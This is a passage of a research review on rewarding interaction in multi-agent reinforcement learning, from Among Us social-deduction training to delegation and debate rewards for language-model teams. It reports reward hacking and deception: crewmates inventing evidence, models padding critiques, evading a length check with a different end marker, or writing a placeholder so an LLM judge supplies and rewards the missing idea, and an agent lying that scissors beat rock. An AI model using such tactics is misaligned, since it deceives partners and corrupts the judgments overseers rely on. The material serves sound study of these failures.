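*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) rewarded language models for messages that made their listeners more accurate. The models played a version of Among Us in which four crewmates complete tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. The crewmates don't know who the imposter is. When a crewmate reports a body, each surviving player sends two messages of up to 20 tokens, and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting the imposter.

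Before the discussion and after every message, the program asked each living crewmate whom it would vote for and recorded the probabilities. This had no effect on the game, but it supplied two training signals. The listening loss was −log π(q | τ), where q is the true imposter and τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. It trained each crewmate to put a high probability on the right player. The speaking reward was the change in the crew's total belief in the right answer:

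r = B_t − B_t′, with B_t = Σₖ πᵏ(q | τᵏ)

The sum runs over living crewmates, and t′ is the time of the previous survey. If one message raises three crewmates' probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the speaker earns 0.6. Repeating the message earns nothing unless it moves someone's belief again. The listening loss makes the bonus harder to earn with noise, because it teaches crewmates how far to trust messages by comparing their beliefs with the right answer. It penalizes a listener for being misled, unlike a listening term that rewards any reaction.

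The designer has to know the answer during training, and the researchers call this dependence on the task a key limitation. The sum as written also includes the speaker, so a message that changes only the speaker's own belief can earn a reward.

The original 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model each won fewer than 20% of games. Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards improved on both, but the crewmates still couldn't identify the imposter. Even a model that had already learned to identify the imposter soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability. Adding the listening loss produced another large gain, and adding the speaking reward produced a relatively small one. The full system won about twice as often as the one trained on the game's rewards alone. When the researchers then trained imposters against the crew and the crew against those imposters,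 the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the models to listen. Models without the speaking reward already produced coherent messages and often shared their suspicions. This fits the idea that language models can already write the messages and mainly need help using them, although the evidence comes from one game and a small model.

The crewmates also said strange things. They often made up evidence, stating whatever was most likely to get the imposter ejected. In one sample, a crewmate accused the imposter of killing a player who was alive and taking part in the discussion, and the crew still voted correctly. In another, two players announced that they were Player Orange, who was the imposter.

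The speaking reward allows this behaviour because it depends only on whether beliefs move towards the right answer, not on the reasons given. But the experiment can't show how much of the lying the reward caused, because the untrained model already invented a wider context for the game and the researchers didn't compare the rate of false statements with and without the reward. They were unsure whether the cause was the small models' poor recall or something that would persist in larger models.

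Other problems appeared while the researchers were developing the method:

- When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes agreed to stay silent, producing only line breaks. The imposter was then the only one talking, and everyone voted it out. This won nearly every game at first but would have failed against an imposter that knew the convention. Keeping one crewmate frozen prevented it.
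- If the penalty for drifting away from the original model was too weak, the crewmates began to output random tokens and stopped improving.
- Crewmates sometimes used the tokens for game actions in their discussions. Training them to predict their observations as well reduced this.

Judging messages by their content alone can mislead. Under the silent convention, a line break identified its sender as a crewmate, so it could move beliefs towards the truth and earn the speaking reward.

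The imposters received the speaking reward with its sign reversed, so they earned more by moving the crew away from the right answer. They learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse someone else. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter.

### Long messages without a bonus

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, showed that agents can develop long, repetitive messages without a bonus. Finding such messages after adding a bonus therefore doesn't prove that the bonus caused them. In their experiment, a speaker network saw one of 1,000 inputs, some much more common than others, and sent a message of up to 30 symbols. A listener network had to identify the input. Training depended only on whether the listener was right, with no reward or penalty for length.

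The agents nevertheless sent messages of almost the maximum length. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, although the most efficient code would have averaged 2.3. The messages repeated the same symbols over and over, and the most common inputs tended to get the longest messages, the reverse of the pattern in human languages.

Speakers had no preference for long messages before training. With an alphabet of five symbols, untrained speakers would have averaged 7.6 symbols per message if they had to give every input a different message, while trained speakers averaged 27.0. The researchers traced the cause to the listener. They fed several kinds of code to untrained listeners and measured how far apart the messages were in the listeners' internal representations. The trained speakers' long messages were the furthest apart, and so probably the easiest to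 distinguish.

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, measured how much of each message the listener used by replacing one symbol at a time with a random one and checking whether the listener's answer changed. In messages averaging 29.6 symbols, only about 11% of the symbols made a difference, and these were at the end. Yet the agents began to communicate successfully only once their messages were longer than about 25 symbols. The length seems to have helped them learn, even though most of the symbols carried no information afterwards.

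Penalizing length can shorten the messages. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 per symbol to the loss, the average message length fell from 29.4 to 7.2, but fewer runs succeeded. In a version with an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, a penalty of 1 brought the code close to the most efficient one, and the agents failed to communicate when the penalty was higher.

Rita and colleagues used a smaller length penalty that stayed near zero until the agents were accurate. The penalty alone didn't work because the useful symbols were at the end of the messages. Shortening the messages lowered accuracy, which brought the penalty back to near zero. They then trained the listener to guess after every symbol as well, which moved the information to the beginning. With both changes, the average length fell to 5.5 symbols, close to that of common words in four human languages, and 60% of the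 symbols were informative. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, also concludes that longer messages help agents convey meaning correctly, especially when length isn't penalized.

These experiments used small recurrent networks, and language models may be wordy for other reasons. But the designer of any system can make the same comparison by training otherwise identical agents with the bonus weight set to zero and attributing only the difference in message length to the bonus. In a set-up like that of Chaabouni and colleagues, where messages already average 29.4 of 30 symbols without a bonus, a bonus for length could add almost nothing.

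## Paying agents to cooperate, give and punish

Cooperating often requires an agent to give up reward, while sending a message usually does not. In Cleanup, for example, an agent misses apples while it cleans the river. If each agent has its own task reward, it may learn how to help and still earn more by leaving the work to others.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) define a social dilemma in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. An agent prefers mutual cooperation both to mutual defection and to cooperating alone, but it also has at least one reason to defect. The possible reasons are greed, which means that it gains by defecting when the others cooperate, and fear, which means that it loses by cooperating when the others defect.

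### How large a cooperation bonus must be

The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both greed and fear. In this version, the first number in each cell is A's reward and the second is B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by defecting. The gain is 2 if B cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 if B defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so in a single round the only equilibrium is mutual defection. One class of bonuses is proven to leave the equilibria unchanged, so a bonus of that kind could not help here.

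Suppose the designer adds a bonus of λ whenever an agent cooperates. Cooperating is then better than defecting against a cooperator if 3 + λ > 5, which means λ > 2, and against a defector if 0 + λ > 1, which means λ > 1. With a bonus between 1 and 2, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, and one ends up exploiting the other.

A bonus of 2.5 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. Against a partner that always defects, A earns 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates even though its task reward falls from 1 to 0 and its partner's rises from 1 to 5. No flat bonus can make A cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in this game, because overcoming greed takes a larger bonus than overcoming fear.

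The designer could instead give the 2.5 only when both agents cooperate. A would then earn 5.5 by cooperating with a cooperator, but would still defect against a defector. Mutual defection would therefore remain an equilibrium, and two agents that started out defecting would have no reason to change.

### Sharing other agents' rewards

A designer can also make an agent's reward depend on how well its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used the reward

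U = (1 − w)·R_own + w·R_partner

where w is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that counts both rewards equally. They studied Stag Hunts, which contain fear but no greed. Two agents each choose to hunt or forage. They earn 2 each if both hunt, and a forager always earns 1. An agent that hunts alone gets injured and earns g, which is negative. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria.

If g is −6, a selfish agent should hunt only if it believes its partner is at least 87.5% likely to hunt. With w = 0.5 the threshold falls to about 44%, because the agent also counts the injury its partner would suffer by hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either agent's w widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If just one agent's w is high enough, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome that learning reaches from uncertain beliefs. The proof assumes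 that each agent responds optimally to its beliefs and updates them in the right direction.

In experiments with the two-player table, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. But when five agents all played with each other, a single prosocial agent had little effect, though it helped a lot at the center of a star-shaped network. In another five-player game, where the payoff depended on whichever agent made the least effort, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

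Prosocial rewards also helped in grid games and a version of Pong, but they didn't remove the joint exploration problem. In the grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, so agents exploring at random mostly meet it alone. Having one prosocial agent made little difference there, but it helped more in a game about waiting for plants to ripen, where random play often produced the good outcome.

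In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this reward has the same flaw as a flat bonus. Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting only when w exceeds 0.4, but any w above 0.2 already makes it better to cooperate with a defector.

### Penalties for inequality

Hughes and colleagues penalized differences between agents' rewards. For agent i in a group of N, the reward at each step is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1)·Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1)·Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

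The α term penalizes an agent for having less than the others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term penalizes it for having more, which they compare to guilt. Agents collect rewards at different times, so the formula compares running totals of reward, written e, in which older rewards gradually count for less.

If the inequality penalty is applied directly to the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, an agent with β above 0.4 cooperates with a cooperator, because defecting would earn it 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 it gets for cooperating. It still defects against a defector, because cooperating would earn it at most 0. In theory, then, the penalty avoids the flaw of the flat bonus, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

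The researchers tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, the games that Jaques and colleagues later used for influence rewards. In Cleanup, the guilt penalty led two of the five agents to clean consistently, and the group's total reward was high. The envy penalty didn't help. In Harvest, the guilt penalty helped a little and the envy penalty helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it.

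The difference comes from the behavior each penalty teaches. An agent with more apples than the others can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, which makes more apples grow for everyone. An agent with fewer can reduce its envy penalty by fining the others, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. Fines discourage overpicking in Harvest, but they don't teach agents to clean. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties.

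Under the envy penalty, fines in Harvest destroyed a large part of the group's reward. The penalty also produced spite. In a separate game, two agents collected apples in different rooms, and the one with fewer could press a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Agents with the envy penalty pressed it even though they gained nothing by doing so, while selfish agents did not.

The guilt penalty worked in Cleanup only when a large share of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues concluded that agents with the penalty are easy to exploit, but they inferred this from how mixed groups performed rather than measuring directly what a defector gains.

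### Gifts that cost the giver and gifts that are free

Agents can also reward each other. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest an extra action that sent a gift of 1, divided among all the agents in range. They compared three rules:

- The giver loses 1 for each gift.
- Each agent has 40 free gifts per episode.
- Each agent earns one free gift for every two apples it picks.

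If two agents give each other a reward of 1 and each gift is subtracted from the giver's reward, neither agent gains anything. Without the subtraction, each gains 1 without picking an apple.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, analysed gifts that the giver pays for. If agent i gives gᵢ, its reward changes by

σᵢ = −gᵢ + (1/(N−1))·Σⱼ gⱼ

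where the sum covers the gifts of the other agents. Whatever they do, agent i earns gᵢ more by giving nothing. In a single round, therefore, no equilibrium in which agents choose fixed actions contains a gift, and the equilibria are otherwise those of the original game. Paid gifts can't make cooperation an equilibrium of the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can help agents reach a good equilibrium that already exists.

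Wang and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt with gifts of 10. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended in joint hunting:

| Reward for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting alone was heavily penalized and did slight harm otherwise, possibly because the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four in five runs ended in foraging. The researchers attribute the benefit to reduced risk. But in a single round, an agent receives its partner's gift whether it hunts or forages. The gift therefore can't change which choice is better, so it must work by changing the course of learning.

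The learning process also explains Lupu and Precup's results. Without gifts, the agents picked greedily and destroyed the apple supply, and their rewards collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. The same collapse happened with both kinds of gift that took nothing from the giver's reward. When gifts were deducted from the giver's reward, rewards dipped only slightly, and the agents reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

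Generosity doesn't seem to have been the main reason. The agents also had a beam that removed another agent from play for 25 steps. Early in training they often gave gifts at random, and lost reward if anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup believe that agents learned to shoot each other to avoid these accidental gifts, and so could already aim well when apples ran short. Consistent with this, agents with paid gifts removed more competitors early on, and during the collapse period they mostly fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts.

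In every version, the agents eventually almost stopped giving. When the researchers disabled both the gifts and the beam, the fully trained agents picked greedily, whichever rule they had trained under. Agents with paid gifts had temporarily shown more restraint during training.

### Learning what to pay others for

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with gifts because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second network that sets rewards for the others. Training repeats four steps:

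1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its task reward plus the incentives from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy using the total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive network to increase its own task reward in the new episode, minus a charge for the incentives it gave in the first one.

In the two-player Escape Room, an agent can pull a lever, which reduces its own reward by 1 and lets the other leave through a door and earn 10. Pairs with incentive networks came close to the maximum combined reward of 9. Selfish agents without incentives never learned to cooperate, and agents with an ordinary gift action succeeded only in some runs. In Cleanup with two agents, one cleaned while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of agents trained centrally to maximize it.

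Yang and colleagues also paired an agent that had an incentive network with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. With their payoffs, the combined reward was about −3, lower than the −2 from mutual cooperation.

The other side effect was that useless work earned rewards. The researchers tested a Cleanup agent's incentive network on scripted partners during training. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, the network gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses too, probably because the agent's real partner had stopped missing and training no longer gave the network examples of misses to distinguish from successful cleaning.

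### Rewards for punishing

Punishment can protect cooperation, but some agent has to give up reward to punish. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) gave agents a net reward for enforcement. Eight agents ate berries worth 4 each. One kind was poisonous and, 100 steps after being eaten, cut the value of later berries to 1. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which berry was responsible.

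The designer could declare a berry taboo. Eating it marked an agent with a color change that only the other agents could see. An agent gained 15 for punishing a marked agent and lost 20 for punishing an unmarked one. The target lost 35 either way, so even a correct punishment reduced the group's total by 20.

None of these rewards depends on whether the rule is useful. If the taboo covers a harmless berry, a punisher still earns 15 for catching an offender. An agent gains 4 by eating the berry and loses 35 if it is punished, so it does better to leave the berry alone if the chance of punishment is above about 11%. Agents can therefore gain by enforcing the rule and by obeying it, even though the rule benefits nobody.

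A reward for agreeing with the group can have the same effect without a designer choosing the rule. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents had a public record of every opportunity to punish, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Each agent trained a classifier on this record to predict which behaviour the group would disapprove of, and received an extra reward for punishing in line with its predictions.

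If most agents happen to punish some behaviour early in training, the others have a reason to join in. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In two games that required collective action, it reduced free-riding and raised the agents' rewards. But the same process can reinforce whatever pattern arises first, and the researchers found that the resulting norms weren't always better than the alternatives.

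Pointless rules can help agents learn useful ones. Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, a taboo on a poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. The taboo on the poisonous berry raised overall welfare, even after counting the reward lost through punishment. Adding the taboo on the harmless berry raised welfare further, and agents learned to enforce and obey the rules sooner.

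The second taboo helps because it gives agents more practice at enforcement. Spotting a marked agent and hitting it with the beam take the same skills whichever berry it ate. Better enforcement then makes it easier to learn to avoid the poison. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), likewise describes the benefit as an indirect effect on learning norms in general. This explanation gives a designer no reason to keep a pointless rule once agents reliably enforce the useful one. It also assumes that the useful rule is already in place, since the designer chose the taboos and the game marked offenders automatically.

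### Side effects predicted but not measured

Several other risks follow from theory, but these experiments didn't measure them. Lupu and Precup warned that large budgets of free gifts could distract agents from the task. In their experiment, agents with free gifts performed much like agents without gifts. Wang and colleagues pointed out that repeated games can have new equilibria in which an agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift, so an agent might withhold cooperation until its partner gives it one. Yang and colleagues left open how to stop an agent from using its incentive network to exploit others.

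Peysakhovich and Lerer expected prosocial rewards to slow learning when an agent has little effect on its partner's reward, because the partner's reward then mostly adds noise. They also warned that a partner could exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and later work on language models measured this exploitation.

### Language models facing a defector

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models in three repeated two-player games. When each agent learned only from its own reward, models from several families ended up playing greedily in all three games, although they had started out more cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

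In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players divide coins. In each round, each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. They do best over time by revealing their hands honestly and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. Agents trained on their own rewards reported their hands honestly but still tried to take every coin.

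To train cooperators, the researchers rewarded each agent with the sum of both players' rewards, which amounts to a prosocial reward with equal weights. They also tested a reciprocal method called Advantage Alignment. It replaces an agent's advantage at step t, Aₜ, with

Aₜ + c·Hₜ·Bₜ

where Bₜ is the partner's advantage, c is a weight, and Hₜ is a discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages. If the agent has been doing well, H is positive and the extra term favors actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, H is negative and the term favors actions that hurt the partner.

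The table shows average rewards per round over eight training runs. The greedy agent is one trained only on its own reward:

| Training | Playing with its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other. But against greedy agents, they earned 10 points less than they would have by being greedy themselves, and their opponents earned 23 points more. The payoff table predicts this exploitation. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost only a little to greedy opponents.

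Advantage Alignment agents also resisted exploitation by an opponent that was still learning. Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent learned to cooperate. When they instead trained a new agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock.

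The method isn't fully reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need it.

These tests show how well trained agents cooperate with new partners, but not whether their cooperation carries over to new games. The researchers tested each agent in the same game it was trained on, so an agent that learned to reciprocate over coins might still defect, or cooperate unconditionally, in a different task.

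Reciprocity is also harder in larger groups, because an agent has to know whose actions to reciprocate. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), which studies reciprocity as an alternative to shared rewards, is limited to two players for this reason. With only one opponent, an agent knows who defected and can punish that opponent. In Lupu and Precup's ten-agent Harvest, the agents all looked alike, so none could single out those that took gifts and gave nothing back.

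## Paying language-model teams to delegate and debate

In games like Cleanup, an agent can gain at another's expense, but language models that work on one task usually share its outcome. The main danger in rewarding them for interacting is therefore wasted work, such as sub-tasks that nobody needed or discussion that doesn't improve the answer. Gandhi and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison for delegation. They trained a model under two bonuses, one that counted the sub-agents that succeeded and another that averaged their results.

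### A tree of copies

Agents in this study act by writing short Python programs, and one of the functions they can call launches a new copy of the model on a sub-task. The copy starts with an empty context window and returns its result to the program that launched it. Copies can launch further copies, so an attempt can grow into a tree with the agent that received the original task at the root. The researchers capped the tree's depth and the number of steps each agent could take.

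Every agent in the tree receives the reward described earlier, its own success plus λ times the success rate of the sub-agents it launched directly. An agent that launches none gets no bonus. An agent also gets nothing extra when its sub-agent receives a bonus for launching another.

The rule requires a way to tell whether a sub-task succeeded. In the crafting puzzles, a program can check whether the sub-agent made the item. For web research and questions about long transcripts, the researchers used another language model, GPT-5-mini, as a judge. A designer with neither option can give every sub-agent the root's result, but this is less informative, and on the crafting puzzles it lowered final success from 89% to 79%.

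### Counting successes or averaging them

Gandhi and colleagues compared the bonuses on the crafting puzzles, with λ at 0.4 and 50 training steps. With the count bonus, the model learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks. The number of launches and the time per training step rose out of control, and success on the puzzles fell sharply after step 40. Training stayed stable with the average bonus.

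The table shows why the two bonuses led to such different behaviour. A trivial sub-task is one that always succeeds and does not help with the main task.

| What the agent does | Reward with the count | Reward with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fails the task, launches four trivial sub-tasks | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Solves the task, launches one trivial sub-task | 1.4 | 1.4 |
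| Solves the task, launches four trivial sub-tasks | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Solves the task, launches one hard sub-task that fails | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Solves the task, launches the same hard sub-task and three trivial ones | 2.2 | 1.3 |

With the count, three trivial sub-tasks earn 1.2, which is more than the 1 for solving the task. With the average, the bonus cannot exceed 0.4, so an agent that solves its task always earns more than one that fails.

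But the average still rewards useless delegation, because a single trivial sub-task earns the full 0.4. Suppose all eight attempts at a puzzle succeed, and four of them also launch one trivial sub-agent. The root's advantage, measured against the average root reward in the other attempts, is about +0.23 with the pointless launch and −0.23 without it, so training favors the launch.

Averaging also discourages ambitious delegation. A hard sub-task that succeeds half the time earns 0.2 on average, while a trivial one earns 0.4. After a failure, an agent could still raise its reward, and hide the failure, by launching more sub-agents on trivial sub-tasks. Three trivial successes after one failure raise the average from 0 to 0.75.

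None of these problems seems to have disrupted training, but the experiment lasted only 50 steps, which gave the model little time to find them. The comparison also had no version without a bonus, so it is good evidence that averaging is safer than counting, but not that averaging helps. In their main experiments, the researchers used the bonus only for questions about long transcripts, to get delegation started. On those questions, agents that could delegate scored 0.320 on average and single agents scored 0.203. However, the single agents were trained with a context window too small for the transcripts, and the researchers reported no run with delegation but no bonus.

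Rewarding parallel work doesn't always lead a model to launch pointless subtasks. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes a model that splits its reasoning into parallel branches and earns a reward for the resulting speed-up. Its developers saw no clear evidence of redundant branches. They credit supervised training on good examples of splitting, a limit of 40,000 tokens per attempt, and a speed-up reward small enough for correctness to dominate. Because all three were used together, the result doesn't show which mattered.

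### When delegation costs more than it adds

A delegation bonus makes most sense on tasks that benefit from being divided, and Gandhi and colleagues found that this benefit varied greatly between tasks. On a simple email search, agents that could delegate learned faster at first, but single agents caught up. On difficult web research, delegation raised success from 24% to 40%. However, on questions that both kinds of agent solved, the delegating agents used about 561,000 tokens and the single agents about 20,000. The delegating agents also took 18 times as long, because each search depended on the previous one and the sub-agents could rarely work at the same time.

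Forced delegation can make a strong model perform worse. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents on making a language model run more efficiently, and scored them by the income that model would earn per hour of GPU time. When the instructions merely allowed sub-agents, neither of the two agents launched any. When the researchers then required at least five sub-agent tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from $9.70 to $2.09, and the cost of running the agent rose from $42.78 to $69.86.

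In the logs, the agent working alone wrote its own engine that split the model across four GPUs. In the run with sub-agents, one sub-agent advised against such a rewrite and the main agent followed the advice, which may explain the worse result. This comparison is between individual runs, and it tested an instruction rather than a reward. But a bonus for launching sub-agents would have been higher for the worse run.

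### How judges come to reward padding

Designers who want models to criticize each other's answers often use another language model to judge the criticism. If the judge gives longer messages higher scores, a model can increase its reward by adding words that don't improve its argument. Suppose the judge gives 0.5 for a sound objection and another 0.05 for each sentence of elaboration, useful or not. Ten empty sentences then add as much reward as the objection. In group-relative training, if several messages make the same objection, the longest gets the highest advantage.

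The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. It also reports a strong length bias in models that score reasoning one step at a time, so scoring each message separately doesn't remove the problem.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw padding come to dominate a debate. They trained one model in two roles. A solver answered a mathematics problem, and a critic argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker, frozen model then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

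In early experiments without a length limit, the critic came to write much longer messages and won on almost every problem. A critic that wins this often also leaves the solver little to learn from, because correct and incorrect answers earn almost the same reward when the judge rejects nearly all of them.

The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a word limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words depending on the experiment. They then compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the solver trained on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts.

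The critic earned reward for winning, not for taking part, so this wasn't strictly a participation bonus. The result still shows that a competitive reward doesn't prevent padding if length can sway the judge. The 150-word limit also has a drawback, because a critic may need more words to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them.

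### Letting the judges debate instead

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) moves the debate from the model being trained to the judges that score it. The model reads a research question and proposes an idea. Two analysts, both instances of a larger model, compare the idea with the one in a published paper and challenge each other's assessments. A third instance reads their debate and gives a reward of 1 if the ideas match in method and 0 otherwise. The judges write all the messages and receive no reward, although Zhang lists the system among those that reward messages.

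The all-or-nothing reward removes partial credit for extra detail. The researchers also changed the weighting of ideas in training so that length alone would not give an idea more influence. A judge can still mistake a bad idea for a good one. During development, the model learned to write ideas that were too long, too vague, or specific but irrelevant.

The model also learned to write a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." in place of an idea. The judge, which had been given the published abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning. It then found that the idea it had supplied matched the abstract and gave the model a reward of 1.

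To choose a judge, the researchers tested more than 50 prompts and several designs on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. Precision is the share of rewarded ideas that deserved it, and recall is the share of deserving ideas that got a reward:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One call to one model | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

For every 100 deserving ideas, the single judge would reward 49, plus about nine undeserving ones. The panel would reward 30 deserving ideas and no undeserving ones. Salimi and colleagues prefer the panel because rewarding a bad idea teaches the model a way to earn rewards without good ideas, while failing to reward a good idea mainly slows learning.

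The perfect precision is uncertain because it rests on few rewarded ideas. The reported accuracy and recall imply that only about 56 of the 177 ideas deserved a reward and that the panel rewarded about 17 in each run. A judge whose rewards were wrong 15% of the time would still get 17 in a row right about 6% of the time. The researchers also chose the final design using the same 177 ideas. They ran the test five times, but repeating it on the same ideas gives little evidence of how the panel would handle new tricks.

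Experts rated the trained and untrained models' ideas on 30 open questions. On average, the trained model scored higher for novelty (3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38, compared with 2.93), but lower for feasibility (3.13, compared with 3.29). Training doesn't account for all of the difference, because the trained model also chose the best of ten ideas.

### Paying for corrections in a discussion

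In contrast, *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for what they did in a discussion. Several small language models answer a question separately, see each other's answers, and revise their own over one or more further turns. The group's answer is the one most of them give at the end. A trained verifier estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and a model's basic reward depends on the estimates for its current and later answers.

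A simple game shows why the researchers considered extra incentives. Two agents play two turns, and each can either contribute a tentative idea or give its best answer alone. A tentative idea earns R_col, and a solo answer earns more, R_ind. If both contribute ideas in the first turn, they solve the problem together and each earns R_syn in the second. An agent should contribute if its partner does so with a probability p high enough that

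(R_syn − R_ind)·p ≥ R_ind − R_col

If R_syn is 1, R_ind is 0.6 and R_col is 0.4, p must be at least 50%. A bonus of 0.1 for each tentative idea would lower this threshold to 25%. Training both agents together can also help, because each can then become the cooperative partner the other needs.

Park and colleagues didn't pay for tentative ideas as such. They added four bonuses, all tied to changes between right and wrong answers:

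- An agent earns α₁ for correcting its answer when the majority was already right.
- It earns α₀ for correcting its answer when the majority was wrong.
- It earns β₁ if it gave a right answer and the majority then changed from wrong to right.
- It earns β₀ if it gave a wrong answer and the majority then changed from wrong to right.

The opposite changes reduce the reward by the same amounts. A long message that changes no answer therefore earns none of these bonuses. The last bonus is meant to reward wrong answers that contain a useful idea, but it depends only on what happens next. If β₀ is 2, β₁ is 0 and the verifier's score runs from 0 to 1, an agent can gain more by being wrong before the group corrects itself than by being right.

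The researchers tested each bonus at a value of 2. The table shows the share of cases that changed from wrong to right minus the share that changed from right to wrong, for the kind of change each bonus targets:

| Bonus | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| α₁: own correction, majority right | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| α₀: own correction, majority wrong | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| β₁: majority's correction after a right answer | 1.5% | 1.6% |
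| β₀: majority's correction after a wrong answer | −2.3% | −2.0% |

These differences follow from the paper's definitions of the bonuses and its rates for each change. The paper's summary differs slightly, apparently because of an arithmetic slip and two swapped column headings. It lists a small gain from α₀, no benefit from β₁ and the largest relative gain, 17.2%, from β₀, though that is only about 0.3 percentage points because the base was very small. The bonus α₁, which rewards agents for accepting a correct majority view, raised its figure by 1.7 points. It could also teach agents to follow the majority when it is wrong, although agents with this bonus didn't do worse in that situation.

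The bonuses produced a gain in final accuracy that Park and colleagues call relatively modest. Training the models together on the verifier's scores mattered more. Untrained models didn't improve over three turns of discussion, while trained ones did. The trained models were no better at answering alone, so they had probably learned to use the discussion rather than learned more about the subject.

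Training on either task also improved scores on the other. After training on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, groups of three scored 72.0% on school mathematics at the end of a discussion, compared with 64.0% for untrained models. Training on mathematics raised the score on the sentence task from 46.8% to 50.7%.

Most of the reward hacking the researchers describe involved the verifier. At first, the models wrote answers with too little reasoning, so the researchers penalized anything under 50 tokens. The models sometimes got around this with a different end marker, and on the sentence task they produced meaningless text. The researchers then added a check for real reasoning and penalized repeated tokens and text after the final answer. A minimum length can encourage filler if nothing checks the content.

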